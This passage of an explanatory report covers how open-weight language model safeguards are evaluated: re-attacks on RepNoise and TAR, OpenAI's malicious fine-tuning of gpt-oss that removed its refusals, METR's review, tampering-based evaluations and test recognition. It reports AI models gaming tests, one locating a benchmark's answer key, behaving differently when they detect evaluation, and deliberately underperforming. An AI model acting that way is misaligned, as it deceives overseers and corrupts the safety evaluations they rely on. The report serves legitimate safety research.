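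Qi and colleagues first ran the same attacks several times. The original RepNoise test presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training settings, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks on biological knowledge. The original paper had reported that two failed completely and one raised the score to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's highest score was above 60%, not far below the unprotected model's score.

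The originally reported figures all lay within the range of the new results, so there is no reason to think anyone misreported them. But one run shows little about an attack whose outcome varies. Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time. A tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail and recording that the safeguard held. An attacker who runs it five times has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once, and one success is enough because the resulting model can be copied without limit.

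Other small changes had similar effects. Qi and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning software written for the original papers with a widely used standard package, and the attacks became more reliable. A slight change to the training settings made one attack on TAR succeed consistently, where the original attack's results were very uneven and it occasionally failed.

When they looked into why TAR had stopped some attacks, they found that the first few steps of fine-tuning changed the weights enormously, which seemed to wreck the model before it could relearn anything. An attack that avoided this early instability recovered most of the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with the older version of T and believed they had overcome it.

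The standard WMDP test also proved an unreliable measure of dangerous knowledge, even in an unmodified model. In this test, the tester presents a bare question and checks which of the letters A to D the model rates most likely. The first public TAR model scored about 25%, which is what random guessing would give. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format that Llama 3 normally uses, and had people or GPT-4o read the answers. The score rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

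A second version of the TAR model fixed this weakness but was oversensitive to harmless questions about biology. The original tests could have missed this side effect because their measure of ordinary ability left out subjects related to the restricted one. Qi and colleagues also found that the TAR model did worse on a wider range of ordinary tasks and answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

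### Was the knowledge gone?

Both safeguards were supposed to remove dangerous information from the model. Qi and colleagues tested this, reasoning that if a model has really lost its knowledge of a subject, training it on unrelated material cannot bring that knowledge back.

The model protected with RepNoise largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Earlier researchers had identified data of this kind as particularly damaging to safety training, but the examples contained no harmful answers for the model to learn from. The model protected with TAR regained most of its score on biological weapons questions after fine-tuning on the ordinary text that TAR's developers had used to preserve the model's other abilities.

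The knowledge must therefore have been in the weights all along. The 2023 studies had reached the same conclusion about refusal training, and these results extend it to methods designed to do better. Qi and colleagues advise researchers to be careful with words such as "unlearning" and "forgetting", which describe what a developer hopes the training has done. Developers can instead leave the dangerous material out of the training data, which Bengio and colleagues report can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added later.

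These experiments tested two methods on fairly small models, so they don't prove that a durable safeguard is impossible. Qi and colleagues accept that both methods may make some attacks harder and that later versions may do better. The second TAR model fixed a fault in the first, but a new version doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

### A safeguard test has the same gap as a model test

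A test of a safeguard covers only some of the attacks that are possible within a budget, so it too gives a lower bound:

average over the tested attacks ≤ worst tested attack ≤ W(M, b).

The first version of the TAR paper gave the average as its main result, which is the least informative of the three for security. According to Qi and colleagues, the paper reported that TAR withstood most of 28 "adversaries", but in the biology test 20 of these were variations of one kind of fine-tuning on a single dataset. Two of the 28 used a popular form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power, and these largely broke the safeguard, as the TAR paper itself reported. An average can hide such failures. In an invented example where 26 attacks leave a model at 27% and two bring it up to 65%, the average is about 30%, which makes the safeguard look almost completely successful even though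 a real attacker would choose one of the two attacks that work.

The number of attacks in a test is therefore a poor guide to its strength. Qi and colleagues want testers to study how a particular defence works and design attacks against it, as they did when they investigated the early instability in TAR. They also want testers to repeat each attack with different random choices, use more than one measure of harm, and check a wide range of ordinary tasks for side effects. They point out that the same cycle went on for years in research on protecting image classifiers from manipulated pictures, where leading conferences accepted defences that slightly different attacks then broke.

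Even thorough testing can't cover every possible change to the weights, so Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim protection only against a defined attacker. They compare this to the rating system for safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can judge whether 15 minutes is enough, and nobody takes the rating to mean that the safe is impossible to open. A similar claim about an AI model would state the methods of attack, the computing power and data allowed, the number of attempts, and the worst result. Even a safeguard that only prevents customers from accidentally weakening a model's refusals would be useful, provided nobody presents it as protection against terrorists.

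The claims for TAR became more modest. Qi and colleagues quote the original paper as claiming resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version, which cites their work and thanks several of them for discussions, claims resistance to hundreds of steps. But even a well-defined claim about fine-tuning doesn't cover other attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own computers may not need to retrain it, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

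The details of these tests will matter more if access to models depends on them. Toh and Jain propose that regulators allow the broadest access to models that developers have shown to be safe, and for open weights they treat safeguards surviving hostile fine-tuning as the decisive evidence. By the standards of mid-2024, a developer could have met such a requirement in good faith by running each attack once and reporting the average. A workable rule would have to specify who chooses the attacks, how many times they run each one, and whether the worst result counts.

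## August 2025: OpenAI retrains its own model to be dangerous before releasing it

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, including tasks that would help an attacker. They called this malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

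The developers of Llama 3 and Gemma had estimated the potential for harm by measuring how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI team that ran the experiment, thought these figures were useful but had a key flaw, because they described only the released version of a model and a determined attacker would retrain it. OpenAI had already told the NTIA that testers should try out the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model, as it noted in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety report it published with the weights.

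OpenAI's gpt-oss did well on tests of the older kind. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe answers to its standard set of requests for help with violent crime. When OpenAI wrapped requests about non-violent crime in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, 97.9% of the answers were still safe. One further round of training then reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to almost zero.

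### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues chose a budget for the attacker, b in the earlier notation. They assumed a technically skilled group that had good software for large-scale training, could collect specialist data, and could spend millions of dollars on computing. That computing budget is at least 5,000 times the $200 that was enough to strip the refusals from Llama 2 in 2023. They also assumed the group could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

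This last assumption is more about know-how than money. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At $2.50 an hour, that comes to about $5 million, which is within the imagined attacker's budget. But this figure excludes the data, the failed experiments and the staff who know how to do it. Groups that have all of these gain the least from OpenAI's weights, so it was reasonable to leave them out. Some actors still fall between these groups and the imagined attacker. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, noted that OpenAI had not asked it about better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result.

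OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. In biology, a model reaches the danger level, which OpenAI calls "High", if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of their study because gpt-oss was far from High in that category and they thought fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

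### Refusals first, then skill

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They ran it with the software OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. This let them add skills while largely preserving the model's ability to reason.

In the first stage, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals almost disappeared, and the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, stayed about the same.

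OpenAI then made separate versions of the model for biology and hacking. For biology, it trained the model to research questions with a web browser and to answer questions from public and in-house collections. Early results showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI added training data for that skill. Assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, which suits a test meant to represent a skilled group. OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

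Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their method and kept the retrained models private, to avoid helping attackers. This seems right, but it makes the experiment hard to check. Qi and colleagues had found the weaknesses in TAR by downloading the protected models and attacking them again. Outsiders can download gpt-oss and attack it themselves, but they can't inspect OpenAI's attack to judge how good it was.

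### Biology: two low scores with different causes

OpenAI relied mainly on four biology tests:

- Gryphon Free Response asks for long written answers about creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release.
- The tacit knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn only by working in the field.
- ProtocolQA describes a laboratory procedure with a mistake in it and the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure.
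- TroubleshootingBench does much the same with 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work. They are not available online, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

The expert baselines in the table are OpenAI's. The model's scores come from the website Paper Notes, which summarizes the paper by Wallace and colleagues.

| Biology test | gpt-oss-120b as shipped | Fully retrained | Expert baseline |
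|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 0% | 71.5% | about 20% |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0% | 75.7% | 80% |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5% | 28.2% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0% | 25.7% | 36.4% |

The shipped model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. According to the same summary, removing the refusals raised the score to 62.5%, and the browser and biology training added another 9 points. About seven-eighths of the final score therefore came from ability the shipped model already had. With only its refusals removed, the model scored far above the expert baseline.

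The shipped model answered ProtocolQA's questions because they are harmless, but got almost three-quarters of them wrong. There were no refusals for retraining to remove, and training aimed at this skill raised the score by less than two points. The retrained model scored about half the expert baseline and well below the median expert's 42%. The shipped model had scored low on both tests, but retraining showed that only the ProtocolQA score reflected a lack of ability.

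The tacit knowledge result depends on which expert score the models are compared with. The 80% baseline is the score of a group of experts, taking their most common answer to each question. A single expert who did better than 80% of the others scored 63%, and OpenAI reports that every model it tested beat that.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained model with other models, including o3, a strong hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to get a generous estimate of what people could obtain from the hosted model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. The retrained gpt-oss did one point better than o3 on tacit knowledge and worse on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and the two models did about equally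 well on average.

The other comparisons were with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was the strongest open model overall, but usually not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. It was clearly ahead of all three only on TroubleshootingBench, where the shipped version was also clearly ahead.

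On Gryphon Free Response, where retraining made the most difference, the retrained gpt-oss scored within the margin of error of all three. The rise from 0% to 71.5% is strong evidence that a refusal score shouldn't be trusted, but it adds little to the marginal risk of releasing the model, because people could already download models that did as well.

### Hacking: little to unlock

Retraining made much less difference to the model's hacking ability. OpenAI tested this with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system or decodes something to find hidden text. It also used cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to carry out several steps in sequence.

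On the professional-level challenges, the retrained model improved slightly, but within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that it scored 3 points below o3. On the five cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without help. Wallace and colleagues, who tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, saw some successes when they gave the models hints, but OpenAI saw none with hints in its tests for the model card.

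Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The shipped model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its results. The browser hardly helped. Even after training, the model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking itself. For example, the model wasted time on slow commands or gave up too early on an approach that was working. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general work with tools, and a few hundred hacking puzzles did little to correct these problems.

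An attacker can also simply keep trying. Let p be the success rate of a single attempt and k the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. But a model that fails at a puzzle often fails again in the same way, so Wallace and colleagues used the formula

success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where an α below 1 means that each further attempt helps less. Suppose that p is 5%. If α is 1, it takes about 27 attempts to reach a success rate of 75%. If α is 0.5, it takes about 730.

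Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula to gpt-oss's scores and made what they call a naive estimate that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. A well-resourced group searching published code for weaknesses on its own computers can tolerate hundreds of failures, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably can't.

### Half the biology data

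OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the training text and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology-related collections.

To see what effect halving the biology data had on gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They trained away o4-mini's refusals with the same data they had used for gpt-oss. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two models performed about equally well, so halving the data seemed to have had no substantial effect.

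Wallace and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because if gpt-oss had lost so little, attackers might not gain much by training it on more biology. That is plausible for ordinary biology text, such as textbooks, but an attacker might gain more by training on the hazardous documents that the filters removed. Wallace and colleagues list among their study's limits the possibility that those documents would have added more than their own method did.

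Casper and colleagues cite the result as a case of ineffective filtering, and contrast it with studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and complain that developers often leave out basic facts such as how much data they removed. Halving may have had little effect because a model that sees a fact 50 times in training instead of 100 may learn it just as well. The comparison also involves two different models, so other differences in their training could have hidden an effect. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer removed a subject completely.

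### How the results entered the release decision

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss but did not set out to decide whether it was safe to release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed their tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity, even after retraining with OpenAI's best methods. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss.

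OpenAI had one argument about absolute risk and another about marginal risk. The absolute argument depended heavily on o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the argument was that the retrained gpt-oss should be below High too because it was weaker than o3 overall. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology, which suggests that the threshold lay between o3 and ChatGPT agent. As METR pointed out, OpenAI did not publish the exact criteria, so readers can check how the models rank but not where OpenAI set the threshold.

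The marginal argument became stronger while OpenAI was still testing. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Then two other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI tested and found competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. These models raised the baseline, so the marginal risk of gpt-oss fell even though gpt-oss had not changed. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of such releases could bring open models to High without any clear jump.

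They also conceded that gpt-oss might add a small amount to the biological capabilities already available. Their original abstract said that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Wallace and colleagues instead wrote that the results led them to believe that the net new harm "is limited". Since that still means some harm, the tests alone could not determine whether to release the model, and OpenAI also had to judge that the benefits were worth it.

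### Does a simulated attack give an upper bound?

OpenAI says it designed its biology tests to measure the model's "upper-bound capabilities". In the same document, it warns that its cybersecurity results are probably "lower bounds" because better methods could raise them substantially, a warning that applies equally to the biology results.

Call OpenAI's retrained model M*. It is one of the models that someone could make from gpt-oss within the budget, so C(M*) can't be higher than W(M, b), the most dangerous capability that anyone could get out of gpt-oss for the same money. Let g be the difference between them:

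g = W(M, b) − C(M*) ≥ 0.

If T is the danger threshold, the release is safe against this attacker when W(M, b) < T, which is the same as

g < T − C(M*).

A developer therefore has to give good reasons to think that nobody within the budget will beat its own attack by more than the remaining margin, but it doesn't have to find the worst possible attack.

The margin differs greatly between tests. OpenAI's thresholds are not public, but the expert baselines are a rough substitute. On ProtocolQA, the retrained model was about 26 points below the baseline, so an attacker would have to do far better than OpenAI to reach it. The margin was about 11 points on TroubleshootingBench and only about 4 on tacit knowledge, and there was no margin on Gryphon Free Response. The case that gpt-oss is below High is therefore much stronger if a model has to be good at all of these tasks to be dangerous than if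 one or two are enough.

OpenAI had reasons to think that g was small. Few attackers have its expertise or its training software. Its researchers also looked for easy improvements and found none. In hacking, they tried three other ways to raise the model's score, and none added more than four percentage points. In biology, having the model answer a question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. One outside reviewer recommended using a related technique on all of the tests, which was to count the best of several attempts. OpenAI declined because it had already tried this in part and expected little further gain.

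But Wallace and colleagues list ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. The hacking set, for instance, contained no real, previously undiscovered software flaws. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had got better results from systems in which a model keeps track of its progress and delegates parts of the work. This matters particularly for hacking, where poor organisation caused many of the model's failures. Specialist software or a combination of several models might also have helped.

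Wallace and colleagues also did not study some ways of modifying a model, such as merging it with another model or editing its weights directly. Casper and colleagues consider it an open problem which modifications a worst-case test should include. They also cite research in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model's performance well above what its developer had advertised.

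The gap can also grow after the release, as attackers' tools and data improve. The best reply is that attackers will also have better open models to start from, and few will bother with gpt-oss. This is a good reply on marginal risk but not on absolute risk, since a model that could do serious harm in 2027 is no less dangerous because a newer one could do more.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

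OpenAI retrained its own model but not the open models it compared it with. Wallace and colleagues said that they lacked the capacity to do so, and acknowledged that they were underestimating what attackers could do with the other models. This makes the marginal argument more cautious, because it understates A(b), the capability already available to an attacker, and so overstates the increase due to gpt-oss. If a retrained gpt-oss only roughly matches models that nobody has retrained, it would probably do worse against retrained ones. The conclusion would fail only if later attackers made gpt-oss much more capable than OpenAI did and could not do the same with the other models.

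Using o3 without refusals has the opposite effect, because it counts a hosted model's full capability. One reviewer suggested counting closed models' refusals as failures. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions in most of these tests, so the result would reveal little about malicious tasks. OpenAI is probably right, and its reply points to a general weakness of harmless test questions. In any case, OpenAI's claim about marginal risk rests mainly on the comparison with open models.

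Wallace and colleagues also caution that their results are noisy, with margins of error of several percentage points on some tests. A rough calculation shows what this affects. ProtocolQA has 108 questions. If each answer is an independent trial, a score of 28% has a standard error of

√(0.28 × 0.72 / 108) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 points. The usual 95% interval then runs from about 20% to 37%. All of this is below the median expert's 42%, so the shortfall against experts is unlikely to be an accident. But the interval is much too wide to rank two models that are a few points apart. When OpenAI finds gpt-oss "within noise" of another open model, the two may be equally capable, or the test may be too small to show the difference.

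A more basic problem is that OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps novices, while most of the tests compare the model's written answers with those of experts. A model that is worse than a PhD scientist at correcting a laboratory procedure may still be much better than a novice working alone. But good written answers don't give anyone practical laboratory skill, and gpt-oss can't process images, which limits its use at the bench. The scores could therefore overstate or understate the danger. To measure it directly, researchers would have to compare what novices achieve with and without the model.

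Wallace and colleagues also mention that the scores don't measure how easy a model is to use. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller model runs on machines with as little as 16. A model that is no more capable than its rivals but cheaper to run could still put a dangerous capability within reach of more people. Unreliable answers reduce this danger. On a set of short factual questions, without access to the web, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 78% of the time, and a novice would often be unable to tell which answers were wrong.

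### Use of the method since

Wallace and colleagues hoped other developers would find the approach useful, and at least one has since done something similar. Thinking Machines says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the worst-case capabilities of its Inkling models.

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models built on gpt-oss that check whether text complies with a written policy. OpenAI's technical report on these models gives baseline safety evaluations, with the original gpt-oss models for comparison. The 2025 experiment is still relevant to them because an attacker could make anything from gpt-oss that they could make from gpt-oss-safeguard, though they would also have to do the training that turned one into the other.

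A developer has to repeat the whole test for each new and more capable model, and Wallace and colleagues expected it to become harder to pass. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High. Developers would then need new safeguards to keep releasing weights safely, such as ways to prevent people from training a model for particular tasks, and society would need better defences against biological and cyber attacks.

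## October 2025 to 2026: checking whether the tests themselves are sound

OpenAI kept its retrained versions of gpt-oss private, so readers of its results had to trust that it had run the tests well. Before the release, it asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR published an account of its review on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after OpenAI published the weights.

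### METR's review of the gpt-oss method

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper, details of the training data and a one-hour question session. It required their recommendations to concern catastrophic risk and either additional tests or better elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do. OpenAI also had to be able to carry out the recommendations within 14 working days, using data it could obtain.

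METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting 9. METR counted 8, plus one partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted 5 of the 7 recommendations on elicitation but only 2 of the 6 for additional tests. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones.

The most important correction concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to fix a faulty laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought that whether OpenAI rated a model as High might depend on this one test, and asked for extra checks on it. An earlier version of the test overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA in its decision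 because it measured real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information.

METR had less success with the thresholds. It asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model as High, and OpenAI replied that it weighs test results together with other evidence, such as the available safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning set in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Setting a threshold in advance stops a developer from moving it after seeing the score, but outsiders can't confirm that it wasn't moved unless they know what it was. METR suggested that developers could share their thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

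METR's review did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says these conditions did not change its conclusions, but it removed a comparison between the draft and final papers because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

The review is good evidence that OpenAI's test was better than it would otherwise have been. Outsiders with relevant expertise found faults, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six urgent points. But METR gave no opinion on the release itself, so the review doesn't count as outside approval of it.

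### Is the tested model the published one?

When the reviewers first examined the method, OpenAI had applied it only to the hosted model o4-mini. It then retrained gpt-oss-120b, but started from a copy of the weights saved shortly before training was complete. Wallace and colleagues wrote that this version had similar capabilities to the final one, but warned that their figures were not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which came from the release version.

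The difference was probably small. But the two documents disagree about whether any model could complete the simulated network attacks when given hints, and readers can't tell whether the version, the test or chance explains this. OpenAI also published gpt-oss-20b without retraining it in the same way, on the reasonable assumption that the smaller model would be less dangerous than the larger one.

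The notation used for OpenAI's experiment shows when such a mismatch matters. There, C(M*) was the capability of the developer's own retrained model, T the danger threshold, and g the amount by which the best possible attack would beat the developer's. Let δ be the amount by which the published version's worst case exceeds the tested version's. The release is then safe against the assumed attacker only if

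g + δ < T − C(M*).

A δ of two points would hardly matter on ProtocolQA, where the retrained model scored about 26 points below the expert baseline, but it would halve the four-point margin on the tacit knowledge test.

A developer can avoid the problem by repeating its most important tests on the exact file it plans to publish. Outsiders can then run the simpler tests on the same file, which is an advantage of open weights. A downloaded file stays the same until its owner changes it, but the developer of a hosted model can change it at any time, so last month's test results may not apply to the model customers use now.

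### Leaked answers

A model can also get a high score because the answers were in its training data, or because it looked them up during the test with a web browser. For the hacking challenges, OpenAI used o3 to list websites with solutions and blocked them all, along with almost any page that mentioned a challenge by name. It saw no cheating. For ProtocolQA, which uses published procedures, OpenAI blocked certain websites, ran software to flag suspicious browsing, and had people check every flagged case.

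It can be hard to keep test answers from a capable model. In March 2026, Anthropic reported an incident that occurred while it was running its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), the questions were so oddly specific that the model inferred it was taking a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. Blocking websites prevents this only if the blocklist includes every place where the answers can be found.

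Leaked answers usually make a model look more capable than it is. If the developer is comparing the model with a fixed danger threshold, this makes the developer more cautious than necessary. But leaks can also make the marginal risk of a release look smaller than it is. Suppose a new model would score 60 on a fair test and the best existing open model would score 50, so the release adds 10 points. If the existing model has seen some of the answers and scores 60, the release appears to add nothing. A developer that cares about marginal risk therefore has to guard against leaks to competitors' models as carefully as leaks to its own.

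### Tests that alter the model

Weak elicitation instead lowers a score, making a model look less capable than it is. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. The result can depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attacks they try and which tools the model can use.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much testers miss if they only question a model. They point out that nobody can try every question, because there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the known universe. The worst answer a tester finds is therefore only a lower bound on how bad the model's answers could be. Engineers design buildings to carry several times their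 expected load, and Che and colleagues applied the same principle to AI. They proposed testing models under attacks that change the model itself, even if its users will only be able to send it prompts.

They started with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method, at different stages of training, and added a public TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They tried 11 attacks on each. Five used only prompts, and six tampered with the model by changing its weights or the internal signals it produces while processing text. The table gives scores on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing scores about 25%, for the original model and the best version from four of the methods.

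| Method | Before attack | After strongest prompt attack | After strongest tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting shows the problem most clearly. A tester who used only prompts would have seen a score of 28% at most, close to guessing, and could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised the score to 66%, almost as high as the original model's.

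The attacks also needed little fine-tuning, never more than 16 steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. One step using 64 examples can hardly have taught the models much biology, so here too most of the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

TAR was the exception, but the protected model was hardly usable. It scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

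Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering with a model could help testers anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has thought of yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. When they repeated the comparison with a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had no access to, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuning test is therefore a fairly cautious guide to what future prompts might achieve, which makes it useful for hosted models too. For an open-weight model, the test also measures a direct risk, because attackers can fine-tune their own copies.

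All of these models were derived from one fairly small model, so the exact numbers may not apply to others. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of the same model trained by other developers, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompting, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one kind of attack predicts success with the other.

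Casper and colleagues looked for tests of this kind in the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded model families released in 2025 and found them only in the one for gpt-oss. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

### Models that recognise tests

A test of how a model tends to behave is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among the reasons to doubt some assessments and adds that laboratory tests still predict worst-case real-world risks poorly.

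Several groups have since measured how well models recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which kind each record was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

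These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks it directly. They don't show that it would think about the question unprompted, or act differently if it did. Li and colleagues assumed that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. They also found that the models' answers depended partly on which AI system had produced the record, so the scores may reflect differences in style between those systems as well as actual signs of a test.

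Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found such signs on about 26% of problems in a well-known programming test and 16% in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models studied represented test prompts and real prompts differently, with an AUROC above 0.7. A tester who reads only the model's output could miss this recognition, because the model may not mention it.

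*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from the UK AI Security Institute. The models tested were barely better than chance at telling records of the institute's staff really using a programming assistant from simulated runs of ordinary programming tasks. But when asked, they could recognise the institute's tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research. Testers can apparently make the setting realistic, but a scenario that has to give the model an opportunity for sabotage is harder to disguise.

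There is some evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that when OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was being tested, its covert misbehaviour increased. When they added such reasoning, misbehaviour decreased. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that models have also deliberately underperformed on tests of ability.

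Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the difference directly:

difference = rate of a behaviour in tests − rate in real use.

In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer wants to claim that it schemes in at most 10% of real use. If other evidence puts the real rate 20 percentage points above the test rate, the real rate is 25%, and the claim is false even though the test result was well within the limit.

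Running more tests and averaging the results doesn't solve this. Suppose half of a developer's scenarios look like tests and half look like ordinary use. One model behaves well in all the test-like scenarios and none of the ordinary ones, while another behaves well half the time in both. Both score 50%, but the first would be far more dangerous in practice. The developer has to report the results for each kind separately, but some tests have no realistic version.

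A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, whether or not it recognised the test. Recognition casts much more doubt on a claim that a model rarely misbehaves. Malicious fine-tuning gives some protection against deliberate underperformance because it rewards the model for doing well at the task, but it can't guarantee that the model shows everything it can do.

Open weights make this kind of fault easier to investigate. Anyone with the weights can examine a model's internal signals and change them to see whether its behaviour changes, which outsiders usually can't do with a closed model. After publication, outsiders can only report what they find, but a developer that gives them the weights beforehand can still act on the results.

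### Sound tests and secure releases

A better test gives a more accurate description of a model but doesn't protect it. The table compares testing integrity with deployment security. A protection is considered to hold in the table if attackers with a stated budget can't undo it.

| | Protection holds after release | Protection fails after release |
|---|---|---|
| **Test sound** | No established case for a capable, usable model | gpt-oss: its refusals did well in tests, but Wallace and colleagues reduced them to almost zero with further training |
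| **Test unsound** | No documented case | The first TAR model: single runs and averages made its safeguard look stronger than it was |

gpt-oss belongs in the top right because OpenAI's refusal tests appear to have described the shipped model accurately, and its retraining test was fairly sound despite the near-final checkpoint and the undisclosed thresholds. The retraining test itself showed that the refusals would not last. This doesn't make the release a mistake, since OpenAI's case for publishing rested on what the retrained model was unable to do.

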